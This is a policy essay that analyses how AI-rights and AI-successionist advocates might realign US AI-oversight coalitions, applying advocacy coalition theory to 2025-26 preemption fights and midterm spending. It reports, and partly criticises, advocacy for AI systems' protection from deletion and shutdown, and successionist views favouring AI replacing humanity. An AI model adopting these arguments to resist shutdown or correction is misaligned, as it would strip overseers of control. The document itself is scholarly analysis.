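# How supporters of AI rights and AI succession could change the coalitions in AI safety policy

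## Who are the sides in AI policy today, and what would count as a realignment?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy in the United States is largely about AI oversight, the legal and institutional means people use to test, monitor, restrict or shut down AI systems. Oversight ranges from light, such as requiring a company to publish a safety plan, to heavy, such as requiring a licence to release a model. As of late 2026, most binding rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) are state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Federal agencies also review new models under a June 2026 executive order, but the reviews are voluntary.

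A much smaller set of people care about the independence of the AI systems themselves. Some want AI to hold legal rights, and some want businesses that AI agents run without routine human direction. Others, the successionists, think it acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity as the leading form of intelligence. We can call all of them "pro-autonomy groups". Oversight, especially the power to shut a system down, limits the independence they favour, so they could side with companies and investors who oppose regulation for commercial reasons. They could also divide the people who want AI regulated, some of whom take the possible suffering of machines seriously. Whether either would be a realignment depends on where the sides stand now.

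### The existing sides

Supporters of AI oversight have different reasons for wanting it. The safety coalition consists of groups, researchers and officials who want binding limits on advanced AI because of large-scale risks, such as mass-casualty attacks or a system that escapes human control. Other organisations concentrate on present harms such as discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Privacy groups, consumer advocates and labour unions do much of this work. One privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has contested every federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

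The accelerationists oppose them and want AI developed as fast as possible with little regulation. Gage (2026) calls this camp the Tech Right in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, and summarizes its argument that AI will bring abundance, while regulation protects incumbents and helps China. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are its best-known funders.

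AI companies and their leaders fund opposing sides. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to the accelerationists' campaign network, while Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger rules. Any prediction that pro-autonomy groups will join "the AI companies" therefore needs to specify which companies.

Left-wing populists object mainly to who controls AI and who profits from it, while right-wing populists distrust Big Tech and have turned against data centers. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) places Sanders, a socialist senator, and Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, among the "strange bedfellows" of the backlash against AI. Gage counts left and right populists as two of six factions, along with the Tech Right, the safety camp, an AI ethics camp and a group of pragmatists who work on the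 text of bills. None of the six is defined by its views on AI rights or succession.

### The fight over state laws

These groups have fought mainly over federal preemption, in which a federal law or policy overrides state laws. Accelerationists want a single set of national rules because they think differing state rules slow development. The safety coalition opposes preemption because the state laws are the binding limits already in place.

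Congress's first attempt to block state AI laws was a ten-year moratorium attached to a large budget bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). The vote shows only agreement on what to reject, not a broad front in favour of regulation. Leicht explains in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, an essay from before the midterms, that a blanket ban threatened every group's favourite proposal, so child-safety campaigners, unions and safety groups could all oppose it without agreeing on a single law to pass.

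Quinlan (2025) reports in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November 2025. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, and the White House then acted by executive order. Schneier observes in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that the order challenged voters in both Democratic and Republican states, from California to South Dakota, and so scrambled the parties' positions.

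Leicht proposed that safety advocates and accelerationists bargain directly. Congress would pass strong but narrow rules for frontier models and, in exchange, preempt a somewhat wider range of state laws. Leicht argued that both camps take the technology seriously and were about to lose influence to politicians with simpler concerns, such as jobs and children. If a safety group joined a large anti-AI alliance, its clauses would be the first cut when a bill needed trimming. But Leicht also saw why safety groups might refuse to bargain. If the talks leaked and then failed, they would have angered their allies and gained nothing. The essay therefore recommended starting in private.

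In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that resembled this trade, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bill would stop states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how developers build AI models, though states could still regulate how people use and deploy them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they assess catastrophic risk. The draft defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. The same companies would also face outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times.

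Two safety groups rejected the draft even though it addressed their central concern. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. His group had already begun advertising in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but objected that it overrode more protection than it added.

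Steinhauser's example was state laws on child safety and consumer protection, which are priorities for his allies more than for a group concerned with catastrophe. The sponsors could answer that the draft would not affect laws on the use of AI, but the safety groups believed it would reach further than its wording suggested. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission on AI also rejected the draft, so the alliance of 2025 stayed together when one of its members received a concrete offer.

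Obernolte introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill keeps the audits and safety incident reporting, scales developers' duties to their size, and still aims to replace a patchwork of rules with uniform national standards.

### Political money and the midterms

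Both camps also fought through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the accelerationist network, started in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished the cycle with just over $20 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Andreessen and Horowitz gave $25 million each. The Public First network formed some months later to counter it. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit arm. The company barred the use of its gift in elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) puts the total from AI developers, executives and investors at over $180 million, including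 money from both camps.

Estimates of what the committees spent differ. Gage, using federal filings up to 6 November, gives $27.9 million for the industry side and $44.4 million for the safety and populist committees together. Stan cites a total of $79 million from another tracker. On Gage's figures, the advocates of regulation spent about 60 percent more than their opponents. Leicht had expected the industry side to spend more, and had warned that congressional offices would stop talking to safety groups for fear of Leading the Future's money.

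Of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries, Sledge traces $21.3 million to the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district. Leading the Future attacked Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's frontier safety law, and Public First supported him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

Elsewhere the committees matched their ads to local politics. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found that one ad praised a Utah Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another praised a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate's acceptance of such help is weak evidence of what the candidate or the voters think about AI.

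In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it had chosen. Public First's Democrats won, but its Republicans mostly lost. Republicans did badly whichever AI network backed them, so party explained the results better than AI policy did. Every candidate opposed by two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, lost in the general election, but nearly all of them were Republicans in a Democratic wave, and Gage warns against crediting the groups' money. The industry did lose some of its power to intimidate. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that most of the money crypto and AI committees spent in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

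The 2026 midterms shifted control of Congress to the Democrats. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, counts 256 House seats for the Democrats against 169 for the Republicans, and 55 Senate seats against 44. It describes AI as a newly prominent issue that candidates of both parties campaigned on, with job losses, electricity bills and children's safety as the main themes. These are present harms, and the list doesn't include catastrophic risk. The firm expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas, including questions about how developers test models before release. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) tracks the investigations that lawmakers have promised after Democrats take control on 3 January 2027.

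Observers disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic victories. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that it did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor, but an issue can matter to voters without changing how they vote. The local measures are clearer evidence because voters decided one question at a time, and they went against data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states.

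Hashim expects Congress to pass a law early in 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. That forecast depends on the president. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, stresses that any bill must survive a possible veto and hopes this will push Congress towards lighter rules. By WilmerHale's seat count, Democrats voting as a bloc would need 34 House Republicans and 12 Senate Republicans to override a veto.

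Democrats may not vote as a bloc. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) describe four groups: progressives who want moratoriums and protection for workers, business-friendly members who prefer milder versions of the same ideas, members who would begin with routine disclosure rules, and members who have taken up the safety coalition's demands for independent audits and chip export controls. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the party cannot wait until 2028 to act. Differences within the pro-regulation side matter more now that it has won, because its members have to agree on what to enact.

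### Welfare, rights and succession

People who speak up for machines make at least three separate claims, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the others. These claims are easy to mistake for a single view when the debate sets humans against machines, as Schneier notes much of the popular debate did in 2025.

AI welfare concerns the possible interests of AI systems and the measures that might protect them. A researcher might think there is a fair chance that a language model can suffer, and ask its developer to test for signs of distress. She may still want engineers to be free to delete the model, think it should have no legal standing in court, and expect humans to stay in charge. Animal cruelty laws similarly protect a dog without giving it the right to own property or vote.

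AI rights are legal entitlements that the system itself holds, such as owning property or not being deleted. They usually presuppose AI legal personhood, the status of a system that can hold rights and duties in law. Personhood can be narrow, like a company's, or broad, like a human being's. A commercial lawyer might be sure that software feels nothing but still want an AI agent to own assets and be open to lawsuits, so that people it injures can claim against it. This lawyer supports a form of AI rights with no interest in AI welfare, and may be horrified by the prospect of machines replacing people.

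Successionists believe that AI should lead in the long run. They might hold that intelligence matters most in the universe, and that more capable machines should take humanity's place whether or not those machines have feelings. They need not want courts to recognise AI rights, because legal rights offer protection within a human order that successionists may expect to end.

This difference affects who allies with whom. The researcher might want more inspections of AI laboratories to check for distress in AI systems. The lawyer could support strict regulation of every agent that holds assets. Only the successionist has a direct reason to oppose limits on AI capabilities, and that reason is weaker if they think a slower transition would turn out better. People concerned only with AI welfare therefore don't belong to the pro-autonomy groups, though a dispute over rights could lead them to join.

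### Three tests of realignment

A realignment is a lasting change in who works with whom. Any one of three developments would qualify.

A group might realign by changing its usual allies. An organisation that fought preemption in 2025 and 2026 would meet this test if it spent the next Congress lobbying alongside Leading the Future on one bill after another. Talks about a single bargain of the kind Leicht proposed would not meet it, because each side could return to its old partners once the bill had passed.

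Long-standing partners in a coalition might also split publicly over a binding measure, some working for it and others against it. The measure has to be binding because people can sign a general statement about AI welfare without giving anything up, but they would have to rank their concerns to take a position on a bill letting AI systems own property. House Democrats came close to such a split over the June 2026 draft, when three of them sponsored what their party's own commission rejected. But that was only a discussion draft, and the outside groups mostly stayed together.

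The largest change would be for a new issue to become the main dividing line in AI policy. At present, a group's view on how tightly government should restrict AI developers is a fair guide to who its allies are. The dividing line would change if the group's view on the legal independence of AI systems became a better guide. This standard is hard to meet, because even an issue that crosses party lines may not outweigh party. Data centers united left-wing and right-wing populists in local votes in 2026, but party still divided the candidates on the same day more than AI did.

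A single joint letter meets none of these tests. Signing one requires little, commits no votes or money, and can appeal to people for incompatible reasons. A coalition of convenience, meaning a temporary alliance on one measure between actors whose basic policy positions differ, doesn't meet them either. The campaign against the 2025 moratorium was largely such a coalition, and many of the groups that defeated the moratorium still disagree about which laws they want in its place.

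## How does advocacy coalition theory explain why alliances hold or break?

The advocacy coalition framework is a political science theory about how long alliances like the one against the 2025 moratorium tend to last. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith created it in the 1980s, partly because they thought other researchers followed policies for too short a time and neglected the role of scientific and technical information in disputes. Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, recommend studying a dispute for ten years or more, long enough to see what a policy did and how its opponents responded.

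The unit of study is the policy subsystem, the set of people and organisations who regularly try to influence policy on one subject in one territory. Older research focused on legislative committees, government agencies and interest groups. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith added scientists, consultants, journalists, companies and anyone else who takes part. Subsystems overlap. People who work on AI policy in California also work on national AI policy, and they meet people from electricity policy whenever a company wants to build a data center.

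An advocacy coalition is a group within the subsystem whose members share policy core beliefs and coordinate their work to a significant degree. Weible, Ingold and colleagues (2020) list five attributes of such a coalition in *Sharpening Advocacy Coalitions*: policy actors, shared beliefs, coordination, resources and stability. The campaign against the moratorium had actors, resources and at least some coordination. Its shared beliefs were weaker, since a union worried about jobs and a safety group worried about catastrophe want different things from the state. A year and a half is also too short to show stability.

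### Three levels of belief

The framework assumes that people pursue goals but cannot process all the information that reaches them, so they filter it through what they already believe. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith arranged these beliefs in a hierarchy.

Deep core beliefs are general values that apply across politics, such as how to weigh liberty against security, or which beings deserve moral concern. Policy core beliefs apply these values to one subject. In AI policy, they include views on whether government should be able to stop a company from releasing a model, and whether the interests of AI systems count at all. Secondary beliefs are about how to carry out a policy, such as how often auditors should visit or how much revenue a developer must have before the rules apply. *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how allies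 coordinate, notes that scholars expect policy core beliefs to best predict who works together. Deep core beliefs are too general for this purpose, and secondary beliefs may not last.

People can support the same demand at different levels of belief. Suppose three people want the law to let an AI agent own property. One thinks any mind deserves the means to live independently, whatever it is made of, which is close to a deep core belief. Another wants AI agents to run much of the economy and sees ownership as part of a wider case against state control. The third is a commercial lawyer who wants injured customers to have someone to sue. All three could testify for the same bill. On the framework's assumptions, the lawyer should leave first, because the bill is only a means to her goal and she would accept compulsory insurance instead.

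### Trust, coordination and the devil shift

Groups that share beliefs don't automatically campaign together, because each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Weible and Nohrstedt give three reasons why coalitions form anyway. First, people with similar beliefs can reach agreement with less effort. Second, they can choose how closely to cooperate, from exchanging information or adjusting their plans to suit an ally (weak coordination) to drawing up and carrying out a joint plan (strong coordination). Third, people in a bitter dispute overestimate what they would lose by staying out.

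Coalition members tend to exaggerate both the power and the malice of their opponents, a tendency called the "devil shift". The idea draws on a finding from psychology that people remember losses more than gains, so an organisation that has won as often as it has lost may still remember its adversary as nearly unbeatable. This exaggeration binds allies together and makes a bargain with the other side look dangerous. Leicht mistakenly expected the accelerationists to spend more in the midterms, which fits the pattern, though a single wrong forecast can have other causes.

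The devil shift could move pro-autonomy groups towards the AI companies or away from them. If safety advocates start to see every supporter of AI rights as a front for the companies, they may push some of those supporters towards the companies. But AI rights supporters might equally come to see the companies as jailers of the systems they want to free, and refuse to work with them.

In their review, Wesche and colleagues found that some studies treat trust as a condition for coordination and others treat it as a result. Researchers have also not agreed on how to measure trust. One study in the review, by Henry and colleagues, suggests that brokers trusted by several groups had connected the partners, and that shared beliefs alone had not brought them together. If this is right, supporters of a new cause may end up with whichever allies their existing contacts can introduce.

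### Five hypotheses about coalitions

Weible and Nohrstedt reproduce five hypotheses about coalitions from a 2007 chapter by Sabatier and Weible. The best known is that in a major controversy over policy core beliefs, "the lineup of allies and opponents tends to be rather stable" for about a decade. The hypothesis applies only to such controversies, so a group doesn't contradict it by changing sides over a minor technical bill or changing partners in a dispute that never touched anyone's core beliefs.

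Members of a coalition should largely agree on the policy core and agree less on secondary aspects. Safety groups could remain partners while arguing about how often audits should happen, but probably not if some of them decided that developers needed no binding limits.

The hierarchy of beliefs leads to the hypothesis that an actor under pressure will give up secondary aspects "before acknowledging weaknesses in the policy core beliefs". If so, a coalition whose bill is in trouble will raise the revenue threshold or accept fewer audits while still insisting that limits are needed.

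The other two hypotheses compare types of organisation. One is that government agencies usually take more moderate positions than their interest-group allies. The other is that leaders of purposive groups, which exist to promote a cause, have less freedom to choose their positions than leaders of material groups, which exist to protect their members' economic interests. A trade association can change its position on a rule once its members find a cheap way to comply. A group whose donors joined to stop the deletion of AI systems can't easily endorse deletion, even if it is offered something in return.

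### Four routes to policy change

The framework also covers how policy changes, which is often when allies discover whether they agree. Weible and Nohrstedt call a change minor if it affects technical details or only part of a subject, and major if it affects the policy core of a programme. They describe four routes to major change.

An external shock comes from outside the subsystem's subject or territory. The 2026 midterms were largely an external shock for AI policy, since control of Congress depended on much besides AI. An internal shock happens within the subsystem. A frontier model causing many deaths would be an example. Because people assign more blame after an internal shock, it can do more damage to the coalition whose policy was in force.

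Learning, the third route, is usually slower. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith defined it as a lasting change in beliefs or intentions that results from experience. Opposing coalitions should learn from each other most readily when the conflict between them is moderate, when both must attend a prestigious forum with professional norms, and when the question has accepted theory and quantitative data. The question of whether an AI system has feelings does not meet the last condition well. Opponents might come to accept a test of how well a model can carry out a cyberattack, but no comparable test for feelings exists, so evidence is less likely to settle a dispute over AI rights.

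The remaining route is negotiated agreement. It depends above all on a "hurting stalemate", in which both coalitions find the present situation unacceptable and neither can pursue its aims elsewhere. This may help explain why the bargain Leicht proposed did not attract safety groups in June 2026. Those groups wanted binding federal rules but could still win state laws, and the accelerationists could still turn to the White House.

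None of these routes is enough to produce major change, because a coalition still has to exploit the opportunity. Weible and Nohrstedt concede that the theory explains little about how coalitions do so. The original hypothesis made an external shock necessary for major change. Their revised version accepts any of the four routes, or a combination. This is more realistic but harder to refute, because anyone who looks back far enough will find some shock or some learning before almost any policy change.

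Another of the theory's hypotheses is that the policy core of a government programme won't change significantly while the coalition that created it stays in power in that jurisdiction, unless a higher jurisdiction imposes the change. Federal preemption of state AI laws would impose such a change, letting accelerationists undo California's law without first defeating its supporters in California.

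### How the hypotheses have fared

The evidence on coalition stability is mixed. Weible and Nohrstedt cite six works, published between 1991 and 2004, that together show both loyalty and defection among coalition members. They also report from a 2009 review that subsystems regularly contain one to five coalitions. This range helps describe a dispute, but it doesn't show how long anyone stays on the same side.

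Wesche and colleagues looked more closely at coordination, beginning with 742 papers published up to June 2020 that mentioned advocacy coalitions and ending with 45 documents that deal in detail with how allies work together. Thirty-five of these were empirical studies, of which 17 covered the United States and nine covered marine and water policy, the most common subject. Theories built on such cases may transfer poorly to a technology that changes every few months.

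The review reports repeated support for the idea that people with similar beliefs coordinate, citing seven studies, but it also cites two of the seven as evidence that shared beliefs are not enough. Henry found that shared beliefs had no significant influence on who worked together on regional land use and transport in California. Nohrstedt and Olofsson found wide opposition to fracking in Sweden but only scattered clusters of cooperation. These findings are compatible with the review's support for the idea, because groups that cooperate may usually agree even though many groups that agree never cooperate. A list of organisations with similar opinions on AI rights would therefore be a poor guide to which alliances form.

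Shared beliefs seem to matter more to alliances when conflict is high. In American marine aquaculture, where disputes were fairly mild, public and private bodies worked together despite different beliefs. Even on fracking, a contested subject, a study of three US states found that shared beliefs mattered only moderately. Wesche and colleagues describe "adversarial" subsystems, in which a few coalitions with polarised beliefs each have enough resources to challenge the others and rarely cooperate with one another. American AI policy, with its opposing campaign networks, now looks much like this. But such conditions can change, as they did around Lake Tahoe, where the parties to a dispute over land and water moved from adversarial to collaborative politics between the 1980s and the 2000s.

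Many researchers have confirmed that coalition allies agree more on the policy core than on secondary aspects, though a few have found the opposite. *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) notes that the inconsistencies sometimes result from how researchers define and measure the two levels of belief.

### Defection, interests and young subjects

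This problem of definition weakens the hypothesis about surrender most. Without a rule for sorting beliefs in advance, a researcher can call whatever a group refused to give up "core", and the hypothesis can never fail. For example, the safety groups' rejection of the June 2026 draft by itself fits two explanations. They may have rejected it because preemption threatened a core belief, the need for binding limits. Or they may have always seen the level of government that sets the limits as secondary, and refused a good offer out of loyalty to their allies.

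Researchers also know less about why members leave coalitions than about why they join. Wesche and colleagues distinguish principal members, for whom the subject is central, from peripheral ones. In a study of Danish pharmacy policy, the principal members mostly stayed loyal, while the peripheral members were open to joining another coalition if it gave them more influence. Members may also defect when they are short of money, because an organisation struggling to survive will put its own needs before the coalition's.

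In 1995, the political scientist Edella Schlager proposed remedies: regular meetings, penalties for defectors, and more say for members who contribute more. Wesche and colleagues found little evidence on whether these work, and a gap in research on whether very mixed coalitions lose more members. This gap matters here because an alliance of AI rights supporters and technology investors would be very mixed.

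A related criticism is that the framework gives too little weight to material interests. Blair discusses this criticism in *Beliefs and Interests within Advocacy Coalitions*, a study of Canadian climate policy, and notes that some researchers want to treat interests, as well as beliefs, as a basis for coalitions. The framework's defenders can partly answer the criticism with evidence from Wesche and colleagues' review. Most of the reviewed studies that examined access to resources, such as money, expertise or powerful contacts, found that it helped explain who coordinated, but researchers who compared resources with shared beliefs judged resources less important.

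The framework fits young subjects worst. Wesche and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a subsystem is mature once participants have tried to influence policy in it for about seven to ten years. Ingold and colleagues treat maturity as a matter of degree and look for three signs of youth: a newly framed issue, little or no policy in place, and uncertainty about which level of government is responsible. By these standards, American AI oversight is somewhere between young and mature, and AI rights is a younger subject. Several states have passed AI oversight laws, but the fight over preemption shows that it is still unsettled which level of government is responsible.

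Ingold and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in three Swiss disputes to see how people behave in young subsystems. The disputes were over fracking (at the cantonal level), food waste (47 of 66 organisations replied) and antimicrobial resistance, in which drugs such as antibiotics become less effective (37 of 59 replied). Respondents ranked the importance of values such as public health and economic efficiency, which the researchers treated as policy core beliefs. They also gave their opinions on particular policy measures, treated as secondary beliefs, and named the organisations they strongly coordinated with. The researchers sorted respondents into two groups by core beliefs and again by secondary beliefs, then calculated what share of all possible partnerships existed within and between the groups.

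The results did not follow the hypotheses for mature subsystems. On food waste, 15 organisations, mainly business and economically liberal ones, shared core beliefs but had only 17% of the possible partnerships with one another, compared with 25% of those with the other group. On antimicrobial resistance, five organisations representing farmers, meat producers, pharmacists and vets opposed market-based measures. They had 35% of the possible partnerships among themselves, compared with 16% within the much larger group that disagreed with them. Agreement on measures predicted their cooperation better than agreement on values did.

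Money may be the simplest explanation for those five organisations, since policy measures determine who bears the costs. The study can't show this. It also used small samples and didn't include a mature subsystem for comparison, but it does support earlier work suggesting that new subjects produce coalitions of convenience.

Ingold and colleagues also distinguish two ways a new issue can develop. If an existing subsystem absorbs it, the old coalitions usually reappear in the new dispute. If it becomes a separate subject, beliefs are fragmented at first and alliances are short-lived. AI rights could become one more matter on which the existing sides in the dispute over AI oversight oppose each other, or a separate subject with much more room for unfamiliar partnerships.

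### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle offered a different account of mixed alliances, based on interests. He used the example of American laws that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they wanted less drinking on a holy day, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from a day without legal competition. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to keep the laws, and the bootleggers had profits they could use to persuade them, so the two groups didn't need to meet.

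The Baptists and the bootleggers also did not want exactly the same thing. A campaign that persuaded everyone to stop drinking would have pleased the Baptists but ruined the bootleggers. The exact form of a rule therefore matters in Yandle's account, because it determines whether the commercial partner still profits.

Several groups in AI policy could fill these roles. Accelerationists argue that regulation protects incumbents, in effect casting safety groups as the Baptists and the large laboratories as the bootleggers. Pro-autonomy groups could be the Baptists in an alliance against shutdown powers, where they would supply a moral argument to companies whose real objection is the cost. Yandle wrote about support for regulation, but the same reasoning applies to opposition.

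Under both theories, a moral group and a company can support the same bill, but the theories differ on what happens next. Suppose an AI rights group and a developer help defeat a bill that would let regulators order a model shut down, and the next bill would forbid developers to delete old models. In Yandle's account, the developer changes sides at once, because storing models it no longer sells costs money and limits its freedom. In the advocacy coalition framework, the outcome depends on what the two already believed. A developer that shares the group's policy core belief that AI interests count can be expected to accept some of the cost and try to soften the details. A developer that only disliked shutdown orders was never in an advocacy coalition with the group.

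New evidence would also affect the two kinds of alliance differently. If researchers persuaded most people that current models feel nothing, a coalition built on AI welfare would lose its purpose, even though no company's costs had changed. Bootleggers in the same position would look for another moral partner. An advocacy coalition also requires coordination, while Yandle's alliance of bootleggers and Baptists does not, so finding no meetings, shared staff or joint plans would be evidence against only the advocacy coalition.

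Under the framework's hypothesis about purposive and material groups, company leaders are freer to change position than leaders of AI rights groups, and Yandle's account gives a reason they would. Together, the theories imply that in an alliance between an AI rights group and a company, the company would change position first.

### Applications to AI policy

In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) examined why early AI policy in the American states was often bipartisan. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also studied the debates over four AI laws enacted in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois from 2019 to 2022.

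Jacobson and colleagues identified four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one: how people define the problem, which policy tools they propose, who takes part, and which existing subsystem the issue becomes attached to. In the early years none of these was settled, so sponsors could choose the most favourable subsystem for a bill, a practice they call "subsystem shopping". For instance, sponsors could present a rule on algorithms in insurance pricing as insurance regulation and avoid the partisan disputes over policing. Academics whom both parties trusted also helped them cooperate. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects on which each party already had strong views, lobbyists coordinated more, and legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it.

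The survey had a response rate of about 2%, so it may overrepresent legislators with an interest in AI. The case studies covered only bills that passed, so they would miss any bill that died on a party-line vote. They did examine regulatory laws, which are a harder test of bipartisanship than laws that only set up a task force. The findings suggest that supporters of AI legal personhood would have an easier time among specialists in company law than in a public argument about what makes someone a person.

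*What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, applied the framework to responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI. The responses clustered around beliefs shared across industry, civil society and public authorities, so an organisation's type only partly predicted its position. Lake didn't assume that organisations in the same cluster coordinated, so the clusters are groups of potential allies that may not have acted as coalitions.

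Lake then compared the responses with the EU's AI Act, which legislators adopted in 2024. Beliefs about oversight, regulatory design and administrative responsibility were more visible in the final text than broad ethical or strategic claims. Lake attributes this to institutional filtering, in which officials drafting binding law need enforceable duties and find it hard to derive them from general principles. Lake compared only the consultation responses and the final text, so other causes, such as lobbying in the years between, can't be ruled out. If this explanation is right, the narrowest pro-autonomy demands are more likely to become law than broader ones, because a legislature can define which assets an AI agent may hold much more easily than it can write a duty to respect artificial minds.

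### Predictions for pro-autonomy groups

Neither study was about AI rights, so their results can suggest how pro-autonomy groups will behave but can't confirm it. The framework and Yandle's account still support three predictions that events could refute.

Alliances between pro-autonomy groups and AI companies will form around individual bills. They will end when a bill makes the companies pay for the independence of AI systems, and the companies will leave first. Before they leave, they will stop talking about AI rights but keep objecting to regulation. This prediction is wrong if a company repeatedly funds rights proposals that bring it no commercial return, or repeatedly accepts binding duties under them. That would suggest that the company and the groups share a policy core belief and that a real coalition is starting to form.

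The main coalitions on AI oversight will keep most of their members into the early 2030s, even if AI rights become a prominent subject. Any organisations that leave the safety coalition over AI rights will mostly be peripheral groups that joined for a single bill, or that value limits on developers chiefly as a way to protect AI systems. If a central safety organisation began to campaign against shutdown powers, that would be strong evidence against these predictions. To make the test fair, researchers have to decide which organisations are central before any of them leave.

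Early partnerships over AI rights will depend more on existing contacts and common opponents than on beliefs about what AI systems deserve. Surprising alliances should therefore be common in the first few disputes, and most should be short-lived. If legislatures later pass contested and binding laws on AI rights, beliefs about the status of AI should become better predictors of who works with whom. This prediction would be wrong if groups sorted themselves by those beliefs from the start, or if they still had not done so after a decade of open conflict.

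## Who favours rights or independence for AI systems, and who favours AI succeeding humanity?

Few people campaign for the independence of AI systems, and they disagree about why it matters. The organisations that seek AI rights are small. The best-known protest on behalf of an AI model came from users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, who mostly wanted a product back. Successionists include some eminent scientists who have written books and given talks, but there is no evidence so far that they have built an organisation to lobby for succession.

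### Organised rights groups

Michael Samadi founded the United Foundation for AI Rights (UFAIR), a nonprofit in Houston, in 2024. The group counts an AI named Maya, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, as its other founder. In a press release, *AI Rights Group Issues Global Warning* (2025), UFAIR called on companies to stop deleting AI systems that have taken part in public research, advocacy or culture, to publish their deletion policies, and to convene a review panel before resetting or deactivating such a system. It also called for a global registry of AI systems that have joined in published advocacy, and for ethical rules that distinguish systems with a public record from non-sentient models.

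These demands would protect a system for contributing to public life, whether or not anyone has shown that it can feel. Contributions are easier to verify than feelings, but a user can create a contribution by asking a chatbot to co-write an article. The demands contain no exception for emergencies, so a panel could delay the shutdown of a dangerous model that has a public record. UFAIR rejects the argument that safety justifies deletion. It says signs of memory, self-reference or emotion in a model should be studied, and accuses companies of censoring them.

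UFAIR quotes Maya as saying "This is not a demand for personhood", but Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, says the group wants the broad personhood that human citizens have, including political rights. Brakel writes for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood. UFAIR may want more than it asked for in 2025, but the release does not demand votes, property or free speech. The group reports working in more than 15 countries and gives no membership figure. Its entry in Stanford's CodeX TechIndex directory, *United Foundation for AI Rights*, lists no total funding.

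In *What We Believe and What We Don't Believe*, an undated statement of its positions, the AI Rights Institute dismisses sentience, the capacity to feel, as beside the point. Instead, it wants AI systems that operate independently to answer for their own conduct as people do. Each system would be legally liable for the harm it caused and would have a reputation that affected whether anyone would hire, insure or lend to it. The severest penalty would be losing the computing power it needs to run. People who supplied computing power to a malicious system could also be liable. The institute is already building a reputation register for AI agents, called RNWY.

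The institute denies wanting faster AI development and calls the present pace alarming. It presents AI rights as a way to protect people, and cites the legal scholars Salib and Goldstein (2026), who argue that humans would be safer if AI systems had the right to own property, make contracts and sue. Salib also advises the Center for AI Safety, so at least one advocate of AI rights already works with the safety coalition.

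The institute's plan depends on AI systems responding to penalties. Brakel doubts that a fine or the threat of being switched off would deter an AI system as fines and prison deter people. A company can also make thousands of near-identical versions of a model overnight, and it is unclear which of them should inherit a bad reputation. A reply posted under the institute's statement objected that whoever controls the scores could use them to exclude or coerce AI systems.

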